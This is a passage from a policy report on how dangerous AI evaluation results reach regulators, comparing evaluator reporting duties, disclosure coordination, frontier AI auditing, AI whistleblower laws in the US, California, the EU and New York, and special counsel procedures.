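| Companies fear leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputation | Partly closed. California exempts reports from public records requests, and the EU has confidentiality rules. No federal statute gives AI test results similar protection. |
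| A tester may break the law by obtaining or checking a result, for example if a model works out nuclear secrets | Open. State reporting laws cannot waive federal secrecy law. |
| Employees and contracted evaluators lack whistleblower protection | Partly closed. California protects some employees, but an evaluator who works for another organisation may not be one of them. |
| No clear office accepts voluntary reports | Partly closed. California and the EU have reporting channels, and two US federal bodies accept reports of control incidents and near misses. A model that shows a dangerous skill when its testers ask it to has caused neither. |
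| Nobody has a deadline | Closed for many incidents. Mostly open for test results, except that signatories to the EU Code must send a model report around the time of release. |
| Nobody can settle a dispute between an evaluator and a developer about severity | Open. |
| The US government has no central office to collect findings and pass them on | Worse. The compulsory federal reports that existed in 2024 ended in January 2025. |

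CAISSI's testing agreements make the government less dependent on other people's reports, but they do not help an evaluator who finds something the government's testers missed.

### Who receives an adverse finding

Longpre and Appel want a broader system for independent researchers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a 34-author proposal they summarise, includes a standard form on which researchers would identify the AI system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. Researchers who report harmful answers should also measure how often they occur, because a trick that works once in a thousand attempts may need a different response from one that nearly always works.

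The evaluator's report would go to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to everyone who might need to act, such as the developer, companies that host the model or build apps on it, and government agencies. The public would learn of it after a delay. This is much better than emailing one company, because the same flaw often affects several companies' models. Developers would also promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules, and would let them report anonymously.

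Eventual publication makes more sense for a flaw than for a capability. A company can often fix a flaw in a few weeks, and publishing the details after that helps others avoid the same mistake. If a model is very good at designing pathogens, the developer can restrict access to it, but a description of the method might still help someone do the same with another model. The 2024 coordinator would keep such information among a small group for as long as that was useful.

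*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check a company's safety claims against what it keeps private, using internal records, staff interviews and details of how it trains and uses its models. They would examine the whole company, including models it never releases, which independent researchers cannot access.

They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest is roughly the best of current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second, which they recommend that the most advanced developers adopt soon, requires more access and relies less on the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

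The company's executives and board would receive the full report, including adverse findings, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Regulators would receive the full report "in some cases". That does not settle whether they would receive it when the company does not want them to see it, which is the case that matters most for confidential reporting. Illinois will go somewhat further from 2028 by letting state officials request the full annual audit.

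### When the developer declines to report

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to test an unreleased model under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The evaluator finds that the model breaks into a practice copy of a hospital's network in seven out of ten attempts. The developer replies that a real hospital would have better defences and declines to tell the government.

The developer may be right about the defences, and it may also be acting legally. Federal reporting is voluntary, and the result is not an incident under California or EU rules. The result might appear in the developer's next summary of internal use to California, and in a model report to the AI Office if the developer planned to release the model in the EU.

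Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to an independent body such as the board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This could resolve the matter if a manager who was worried about the launch date made the original decision, but it is much less useful if the board shares that worry.

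After that, the evaluator could go to the government if the contract allows it. The contract could specify how serious a danger must be to justify this, which agency to contact and what to redact, and the agency would receive a largely unredacted report. Without such a clause, the evaluator could rely on whatever whistleblower rights applied, or break the agreement and hope that a court would excuse it. Breaking the agreement would be a considerable risk for a small non-profit.

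Individual evaluators may also face pressure from their own employer, which might lose its best source of access if it upset the developer. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators protected from retaliation by either organisation. People also need to know where to report a danger. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company whose worried employees could warn the government about a dangerous model but don't know whom to contact. The paper suggests a hotline staffed by people who understand AI and national security.

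They would also have the government place its own auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. In the hospital case, an official would then have found the danger, so the developer's refusal to report it would matter much less.

### Should evaluators have a duty to report?

Until governments have their own inspectors, a law could require evaluators to report severe findings directly to the authority. The authority could then learn of these findings even if the developer did not report them. The duty would also help evaluators, who could tell developers that the law requires the report. Companies would find it harder to choose a more discreet evaluator, since every evaluator would have the same duty.

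The evaluator and the developer could both send their evidence to the authority, which could decide whether to repeat the test. The evaluator would not have to prove the developer wrong. This would give them a place to take disputes about severity, which they currently lack.

US securities law already has something similar for financial auditors. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and management fails to deal with it, the auditor may have to report this to the board, which must inform the Securities and Exchange Commission within one business day. If the auditor doesn't receive a copy of that notice, it must send the commission its own report. The FRONTIER Act is more direct because its licensed verifiers would report to the government and the developer at the same time.

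The main objection is that developers would stop inviting evaluators in. Charnock and colleagues warn that even a contractual right to go to the government could make companies less willing to take part. Without refusing outright, a company could offer a version of the model with its safeguards on, shorten the test or tell staff to be careful what they say. Everyone might then know less than before, including the developer, which would lose a chance to find its own mistakes.

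This objection is serious while access is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice at leading developers, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", and a developer could easily decide that a test carrying a reporting duty was not appropriate. The objection is weaker where outside testing is compulsory, as it will be in Illinois, or expected, as it is under the EU Code. Public promises like Amodei's and Altman's also make it more embarrassing to withdraw access, although neither man promised to let evaluators report directly to a regulator.

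Evaluators might also report too much. According to the 2024 proposal, companies unsure of what counts as dangerous could flood the coordinator with reports to avoid penalties. Small evaluation organisations, which could least afford a fine, would have even more reason to do this.

A legislature could reduce both problems by limiting the duty to a few severe capabilities and giving the developer a short time, perhaps 72 hours, to report first. The evaluator would have to report only if it had not received a copy of the developer's report by then. The duty should probably apply only to people with access to non-public systems or information, because the threat of fines would give academics who test public chatbots for free a good reason to stop.

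If lawmakers impose the duty before they guarantee evaluators access to models, developers can avoid the duty by keeping evaluators out. Requiring access first would prevent this.

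## Legal protection for employees who report

Developers can deny outside evaluators access to a model, but their employees run most of the tests and know which results were left out of reports. In the United States, a company can often still fire an employee for warning officials about a danger that breaks no law. California now protects some employees who give such warnings, and a broader federal bill has been pending in Congress since May 2025.

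### The OpenAI agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a restrictive agreement and losing company equity they had already earned. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the agreement barred them from ever criticising OpenAI again, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, apologised and promised to drop the terms from future contracts.

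In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal.

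Lawyers for a group of OpenAI employees also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which forbids agreements that stop people from reporting securities violations to it. This was a clever use of an existing rule. The rule could help an employee who reported fraud to the SEC, but not one who told health officials about alarming results from a biology test.

In a hypothetical example from LawAI, a company releases a model even though internal tests show that, after a little jailbreaking, it gives very effective help with making biological weapons. California's general whistleblower statute would not protect an employee who told the government about this unless the release broke some law.

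The employee could also face a lawsuit over trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

### What the federal bill would let people report

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it as S. 1792 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and Representative Jay Obernolte sponsors the House version, H.R. 3460. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, and it is not limited to frontier developers. They could report three things:

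- a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI;
- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI;
- "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The first item does not require a theft to have happened, so an employee could report that a model's weights were badly protected.

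The third item matters most for evaluation findings. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object to its phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which appears in no other federal whistleblower law. A company could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee had no protection. They propose deleting the phrase and keeping "substantial and specific danger", which courts have interpreted for three decades in cases about federal employees.

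The burden on the employee is somewhat lighter than the paper claims. The bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that they are reporting a violation, so the employee would need good reason to think the company's response inadequate but would not have to prove it. Timing is a bigger problem. If a tester finds on Monday that a model can break into a hospital's network and tells an agency on Tuesday, the company has barely had time to respond, so it is hard to say that it has failed to. The bill therefore protects employees who report a neglected danger better than those who give an early warning.

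The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would require employees to have a reasonable belief for every kind of report. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the standard as good faith, but the bill's text is a little stricter, since an honest employee with a far-fetched theory acts in good faith but may not have a reasonable belief. Illinois's general whistleblower law does use good faith. The stricter standard seems fair when an employee can point to a test result, but it is harder on someone who warns about a danger that experts dispute.

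### Who could receive a report

The bill would protect employees who report to the Attorney General, an "appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect employees who report inside the company to a supervisor or to someone with authority to investigate, and people who testify or help with an official investigation.

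This list suits an industry with a regulator, which frontier AI mostly lacks. CAISSI, for example, doesn't regulate anyone, so an employee who sent it a finding might have to persuade a court that it was a "regulatory agency". The same doubt applies to California's emergency office. The Attorney General and members of Congress are safer choices under the bill, but their staff are less likely to understand a pathogen test. Congress could solve this problem by naming CAISSI or another designated authority in the text.

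Gitau and colleagues want the bill to also cover reports of state AI law violations. As written, it would give no federal protection to an employee who reported only that a developer had broken SB 53.

The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, and it does not extend the 2016 trade-secret immunity to reports of dangers that involve no violation of law. If an employee handed over confidential test data about such a danger, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful. A court might reject that argument, but the employee would have to disclose the data before finding out.

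### Complaints, remedies and contracts

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, under procedures borrowed from the aviation industry's whistleblower law. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the company's decision to retaliate. The company could still win if it showed, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. If the Secretary had not decided within 180 days, the employee could usually take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

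Motive is often the hardest thing for an employee alleging retaliation to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to her concerns. If those concerns qualified under the bill, she would not have to show that they were the only reason for her dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a company punishes an employee within 90 days of the employee's report, as a California law already does.

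An employee may have only 90 days to complain about retaliation. The bill allows lawsuits up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the employee learns the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. But every lawsuit has to start as a complaint to the Labor Department, and the aviation procedures normally allow only 90 days for that complaint. The bill does not clearly replace this limit, so an employee who relied on the six years might be too late to bring a case.

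An employee who wins their case would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill does not specify whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for an Anthropic engineer, of which 44–57% is equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay for one year would be roughly $480,000–620,000. That is about what the engineer would have earned that year, and it leaves out any shares that would have vested later. Courts disagree about unvested equity, so the most senior employees would take the largest financial risk.

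The bill has no fines for companies that retaliate. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, and prison terms for managers who retaliate deliberately. They also want protection for employees on work visas, who could lose their right to stay in the country along with their job. The visa proposal seems especially useful, because money awarded two years later does not help someone who has already had to leave.

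No contract or company policy could waive the rights in the bill, and a company could not force an employee into private arbitration. This would make an agreement like OpenAI's unenforceable against someone who made a protected report. Kokotajlo still would not have had everything he wanted, because he wanted to be free to warn the public and the bill protects only reports to officials or to people inside the company.

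An unenforceable clause can also deter employees from reporting if they believe it is enforceable. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 addresses this by prohibiting any action to impede a report to the commission, even if the contract never stopped anyone. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule for AI companies.

### Why the bill has not passed

The Senate's health, education and labour committee has jurisdiction over the bill. In a letter, 22 groups urged the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

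Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill's Senate sponsors are evenly split between the parties, so a new version may do no worse than this one.

### California's two classes of employee

SB 53 added to the protections that California employees already had. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* divides employees into two groups. Any employee can report a violation of the law to the government, which now includes violations of SB 53, such as a developer's failure to report an incident.

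Only a "covered employee" can report a danger that breaks no law. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. But a court could read the definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who handle catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds an alarming result while working on a product therefore can't be sure of being covered.

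The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk" as the act defines it. If a tester has reasonable cause to believe that a model could attack hospitals without human direction and seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, the act protects the report. It doesn't protect a report that a model can only help a human hacker carry out such an attack, regardless of scale, or that a model gives excellent advice on terrorist attacks with conventional explosives.

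A covered employee can report such a danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' own reports, is not on the list, although employees can report violations of law to it. This is strange because the company's and the employee's accounts of one finding could go to different offices. LawAI adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law.

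Large developers must also run an internal channel that lets covered employees report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on what it is doing about the report and brief its board quarterly. The board therefore hears about a worrying test even if the responsible manager doesn't want it to.

If only a few people saw a test result, the company can probably guess who reported it anonymously, and the act does not explicitly forbid it from trying. The channel accepts any report made in good faith, but the protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". A company could therefore identify and fire an employee who made an honest mistake, and the employee might have no claim under SB 53.

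The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, a hundredth of the maximum fine for SB 53's other violations. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because the employee can seek damages and a court order against the retaliation. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to justify the punishment.

### Is the Californian protection illusory?

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, gives the harshest account of these provisions. Early drafts of SB 53 covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this to employees in critical safety roles, although the governor's expert panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to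 prove how much damage a risk would cause.

SB 53 seems to protect covered employees who report a danger before harm occurs, although the newspaper's comparison of several laws lists employees as unprotected until then. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, but the act uses that definition to decide which employees are covered. Those employees can report a danger arising from a foreseeable risk, which LawAI treats as one of the law's main achievements. They don't have to prove anything about the damage, since reasonable cause is enough.

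Wiener, the law's author, told the newspaper he thought it applied "before or after" harm, which is correct for covered employees who report catastrophic risks. He was less accurate in presenting protection for reporting legal but unsafe practices as new, because the newspaper found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways already protected employees and contractors who reported safety hazards.

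Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower scope. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. This is a reason to control where a report can go, but a weaker reason to exclude a contractor who sends the Attorney General the same confidential report as an employee.

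California's new AI law protects a safety researcher who has evidence of a catastrophic risk, but it gives a contractor with the same evidence almost no real protection. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also sees some good in the law, including its secure channel and its requirement to post employees' rights in the workplace.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

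The exclusion of contractors matters because developers often hire them to attack models and run safety tests. The federal bill would cover them, but it would leave out most people who work for independent evaluators. A METR researcher, for example, works for METR, not the developer whose model is being tested. If the researcher found that the developer had hidden a dangerous result, the bill would not clearly stop the developer from retaliating.

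Congress has fixed a similar problem before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected people who reported fraud at publicly traded companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered employees of a company's contractors.

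Gitau and colleagues would avoid repeating this by protecting anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This test is sensible because it depends on what people can see rather than who pays them.

### Europe and New York

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive applies to reports of AI Act violations. It covers employees, contractors, and relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. LawAI regrets that California does not protect family members, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

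The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, and officials can reply through a secure inbox. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI, but their assessment is not independent because two of them advised the AI Office on the tool.

The directive gives weaker protection to employees who report dangers that break no law. It protects reports about breaches of EU law and about conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. If a provider records a dangerous result, gives it to the AI Office and meets all its other duties, an employee has no breach to report. Protection also depends on where the employee works. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but if the company fires her, she will probably have to rely on American law.

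New York's general whistleblower law, which the RAISE Act leaves in place, is better on this point. It covers contractors and protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A serious danger to one person can be enough, compared with more than 50 people in California. The state's Attorney General also accepts anonymous complaints through an online whistleblower portal. The portal is not specific to AI, so staff would have to recognise an important test result and pass it to people who could assess it.

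| | Federal bill | California | EU | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and contractors, current or former | Employees; for legal dangers, only those in safety roles | Employees, contractors, and relatives or colleagues at risk | Employees and contractors |
| Dangers that break no law | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Yes, if they come from a catastrophic risk | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules | Yes, if substantial and specific |
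| Going to the press | No | No | Yes, under conditions | No |

### Going to the press

Under the EU directive, people can go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. They can also do so at once if they have reasonable grounds to expect imminent danger to the public, or if official channels are unlikely to resolve the problem.

Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for the federal bill, with an exception for classified information. They call this unprecedented in the United States, which may be true for company employees, but federal employees already have some protection. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from certain overnight flights.

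LawAI warns that an overly broad law could protect the publication of hazardous details. But an employee can tell a newspaper that a company ignored a severe biological finding without describing the biology. Congress could protect such warnings without protecting the disclosure of technical details. The threat of publicity would also give officials a reason to deal with confidential reports promptly.

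### Paying whistleblowers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards, whereas the SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Legal 500 points out that AI employees could earn a reward under the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf, but only if someone has defrauded the government.

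The SEC's model of paying whistleblowers a share of penalties fits AI safety badly. A danger that breaks no law produces no penalty, so the whistleblower would get nothing. Even the maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53 would yield an award of at most $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. But 10% of the largest possible EU fine on Alphabet would be about €900 million, and an award that large might tempt people to let a small violation grow before reporting it.

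A fixed payment from public funds would avoid both problems, although officials would have to judge how valuable each warning was. Gitau and colleagues mention another option, letting a whistleblower's unvested equity vest early. This would replace what the employee risked, and the developer would bear the cost.

### What happened to people who spoke out

Few cases are public, and their outcomes differ. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after she protested the dismissal of her colleague Timnit Gebru. Mitchell later said she had been terrified of never working in tech again. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the AI whistleblowers who testified to Congress or signed the "Right to Warn" letter have continued their careers, while some Meta whistleblowers faced years of unemployment, though the Meta disclosures concerned political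 propaganda and the company's dealings with China.

The signatories' experience is weak evidence that speaking out is safe. Only 13 people signed the letter, and six of them were anonymous, so outsiders cannot follow what happened to them. Most of the others had already left the company they were criticising, so it could not fire them. They were also well-known researchers at a time when AI companies were competing to hire people like them. A contractor on a visa who reports a bad test result would be in a much weaker position, and if the company did not renew the contract, the case might never become public.

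## A special counsel or whistleblower office for AI

Whistleblower laws limit what a company can do to an employee who reports a danger, but they rarely oblige the official who receives the report to act on it. Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an engineer could send an alarming test result to the Attorney General and never hear back. Federal employees have a stronger system, in which an independent office can require the head of an agency to investigate their disclosures and send a written response that Congress also receives.

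### Three meanings of "special counsel"

Someone who calls for "a special counsel for AI" could mean one of three very different things.

The Office of Special Counsel is a permanent federal agency that receives disclosures from government employees and protects them from retaliation. If a tester at CAISI believed that her superiors had concealed a dangerous result, she could take it to this office, which could require the Secretary of Commerce to investigate. The office could do very little for an engineer at OpenAI, who is not a government employee.

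A special counsel can also be a prosecutor whom the Attorney General appoints from outside the government for one case, usually because the Justice Department has a conflict of interest. Robert Mueller, who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, was one. Such a prosecutor can use a grand jury to obtain documents and testimony, including a company's test results, but only to investigate a suspected crime. A model's ability to break into a hospital's network is not a crime, although lying to a federal agency about test results might be. A prosecutor could therefore investigate a cover-up but would be of little use for early warning.

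Companies hire outside lawyers to investigate sensitive matters, sometimes under the title of special counsel. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events. It examined more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions. A firm with that much access could investigate an evaluation finding thoroughly. But the company is the client, so it decides who else sees the results, and legal privilege would often let it withhold them from a regulator.

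### How the Office of Special Counsel handles a disclosure

The procedure is in section 1213 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. Suppose the CAISSI tester makes her disclosure on 1 March:

1. The Special Counsel has 45 days, until 15 April, to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information reveals a violation of law, serious mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger to public health and safety".
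2. If so, the Special Counsel promptly sends the information to the head of the appropriate agency, who must investigate.
3. The agency head has 60 days to report back. If the referral went out on 15 April, the report is due by 14 June. It must describe the investigation, summarise the evidence, list any apparent violations and set out what the agency has done or plans to do.
4. The tester normally receives a copy and has 15 days to comment. If she gets it on 14 June, she has until 29 June.
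5. The Special Counsel judges whether the findings appear reasonable, then sends the report, the tester's comments and any recommendations to the President and the congressional committees that oversee the agency.

A disclosure passes the first step only if there is a "significant probability" of wrongdoing, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *What Happens When an Employee Files a Disclosure Claim?*. Staff interview the employee by telephone and look for first-hand observation or documents. A disclosure from a tester with transcripts of the model's behaviour would probably pass, but one from a colleague who had only heard about the test might not.

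The office's main weakness is that it cannot investigate disclosures itself. It also has no say in who investigates them within the agency, so the Secretary of Commerce could give the job to someone close to the manager who suppressed the result. If the agency's report is unconvincing, the Special Counsel can ask for a supplement and tell Congress what is wrong with the report, but cannot order the agency to fix the problem.

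The procedure works better when an agency doesn't respond. If the agency head misses the deadline, the Special Counsel must send the original information to the President and the committees, with a note that the agency head did not submit the report, so the agency can't keep a disclosure from Congress by ignoring it. The agency can get more time only if it shows good cause.

The Special Counsel may not reveal the employee's identity without consent unless an imminent danger or crime makes it necessary. The office puts redacted documents in an online public file. If a disclosure contains foreign intelligence information that is illegal to release, the Special Counsel sends it to the National Security Advisor and the two congressional intelligence committees. An AI office could use a similarly short list of recipients for evaluation results that contain instructions for making a pathogen.

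### What would have to change for a private laboratory

The duty to investigate applies only when the information comes from a current or former federal employee or a job applicant. The U.S. Code also lets the Special Counsel pass on information from some other individuals, but the agency head then only has to explain, within a reasonable time, what the agency is doing about it. It is doubtful that this clause covers the staff of private companies.

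Congress would first have to open the procedure to developers' employees and contractors, and preferably to outside evaluators. It would then have to decide who must investigate disclosures and sign the report. The obvious choice is the developer's chief executive, since agency heads do this now, but the company would then be investigating itself. A company also has less to fear from an unhappy congressional committee than an agency that depends on Congress for its budget, so the duty would need to be enforceable by fines or court orders.

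The alternative is to keep the question inside the government. The office would send the finding to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have to explain what the department had done about the danger. This is closer to the existing procedure, but the explanation would be of little use unless the department could obtain the developer's records, which it currently has no general right to do.

The timetable would also have to be much shorter. It allows 45 days for the first decision alone, which is longer than the six weeks Anthropic's staff spent using Mythos Preview before its announcement.

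### The "urgent concern" route and the 2019 complaint

Intelligence employees have had a separate way to reach Congress since 1998, because their complaints often contain classified information. Contractors can also use this channel. The inspector general of the intelligence community, an internal watchdog, has 14 days to decide whether a complaint about an "urgent concern" appears credible. If it does, the director of national intelligence has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, with any comments. The process should take 21 days, compared with at least 105 for a Special Counsel case that uses all the time allowed.

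In 2019 the director held up a complaint about President Trump that the inspector general had found credible.

| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | In a telephone call, Trump asks Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden |
| 12 August | An intelligence employee files a complaint about the call and related events |
| 26 August | The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, finds it credible and urgent and sends it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire |
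| 2 September | Maguire's seven days run out, and he has not forwarded it |
| 3 September | Justice Department lawyers conclude that the complaint is not an "urgent concern" |
| 9 September | Atkinson tells the House Intelligence Committee that a complaint exists, without revealing its contents |
| 13 September | The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, issues a subpoena for it |
| 25 September | The administration lets the committees see the complaint |
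| 26 September | The committee publishes a redacted version, and Maguire testifies |

Maguire had a legal reason for the delay. At the time, an urgent concern had to relate to an intelligence activity within the director's responsibility, and Justice Department lawyers decided that a president's conversation with a foreign leader was not such an activity. Atkinson disagreed, but he could not send the complaint himself. The law allowed an employee to approach the committees directly if the inspector general rejected a complaint, but it did not clearly cover cases where the inspector general accepted a complaint and the director refused to forward it.

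The complaint took 44 days to reach Congress, which was slow but quick enough to matter. It got there because Atkinson told the committee that it existed, the opposition controlled that committee, and newspapers reported the dispute. The House impeached Trump in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. An AI complaint might not have the same advantages in reaching Congress, especially if few politicians understood why it mattered.

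Congress has since widened the definition to cover intelligence activities across the federal government, so the same argument would be harder to make today. But officials could make a similar argument against an AI complaint. If a National Security Agency employee complained that the agency had ignored a serious result in one of its classified model reviews, officials could argue that testing a commercial model isn't an intelligence activity.

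The route has another problem for AI, because the intelligence director, Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force. A complaint that the task force had mishandled a dangerous finding would go to him, as director, before it went to Congress.

An engineer at a frontier developer could use this route only if the company worked for an intelligence agency and the complaint concerned that work. To cover all private laboratories, Congress would have to let their staff use the route and add dangerous AI findings to the definition of an urgent concern. It should also let the inspector general send complaints directly to the committees.

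### What 30 whistleblowers did

An office can only help if people are willing to use it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) tried to find out what makes people come forward. They knew of only one other paper dedicated to AI whistleblower policy, by Henry Wu in 2025.

Beri and Baker picked 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. They used interviews, news reports and academic articles to answer 58 questions about each case. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Where evidence on a question was missing for some cases, they give a range that covers every possible answer.

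At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and about four-fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, though many had other motives too. At least a third held a grudge, and 27% stood to gain financially.

Most reported the problem within a year of discovering it. Half went first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it. This supports having an external office even where companies run good internal channels, since many people will try the internal channel first and need somewhere else to go when it fails.

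Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common kind, 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly, and four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped the careers of 17–30%.

The findings on what discouraged people from reporting are especially useful for designing an office. At least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Evidence was often missing, so both figures could be as high as 83%. Still, the findings suggest that guaranteeing a response might encourage almost as many people to report as protecting them from dismissal.

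The sample has serious limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only famous whistleblowers who succeeded in exposing something, so it can't show how they differ from colleagues who kept quiet. Only 13% sought anonymity, probably in part because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. The results on motives are more believable, since a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the main motives. Few of the cases resemble a dangerous AI test result, though. Fraud was the most common kind of wrongdoing, whereas an AI employee with such a result may have nothing illegal to report.

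Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. They want the office to accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, secure its computers, and have enough money and staff. They also want employers banned from retaliating, and witness protection for people who receive threats of violence. Finally, they say the office should advertise itself, including through mandatory training, and win endorsements from officials and industry leaders.

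The case for more staff is strong. The SEC's whistleblower programme received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and has 30–50 employees, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per employee. An AI office would deal with far fewer companies, but each serious tip could take weeks of technical work.

Another good suggestion is a separate body to advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report. In California, a safety researcher who misjudges this can lose legal protection. An adviser who understood both the law and the tests could settle the question before the researcher reported.

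The 30 cases give less support to the recommendation to pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, possibly a larger share than the SEC pays, because only four people used a procedure that could have rewarded them. Beri and Baker rely instead on experiments, economic theory and the SEC's record. They also warn that very generous rewards could give companies a reason to resist audits.

### What happened to the Special Counsel

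By law, the Special Counsel serves a five-year term, and the president can remove them only for cause. This seems to have helped some past Special Counsels act independently. *Whistleblowers shun office that's supposed to protect them* (Cohen, 2025) gives two examples. One Special Counsel appointed by Trump recommended that he fire his adviser Kellyanne Conway for campaigning from the White House, and one appointed by Biden criticised Biden's aides. But job security did not guarantee good conduct, because a Special Counsel under George W. Bush received a short jail sentence.

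On 7 February 2025 Trump fired the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, whose term ran until 2029. The one-sentence email cited no cause, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Dellinger v. Bessent*. Dellinger sued and at first got his job back. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cleared to Oust Head of Whistleblower Office for Now* reports that a federal judge ruled the firing unlawful on 1 March. Four days later an appeals court let the removal take effect while the case continued, and Dellinger ended his challenge the next day. He thought his odds in the Supreme Court were "long", according to Bloomberg Government's *Whistleblower Chief Trump Fired Ends Fight After Court Loss* (2025).

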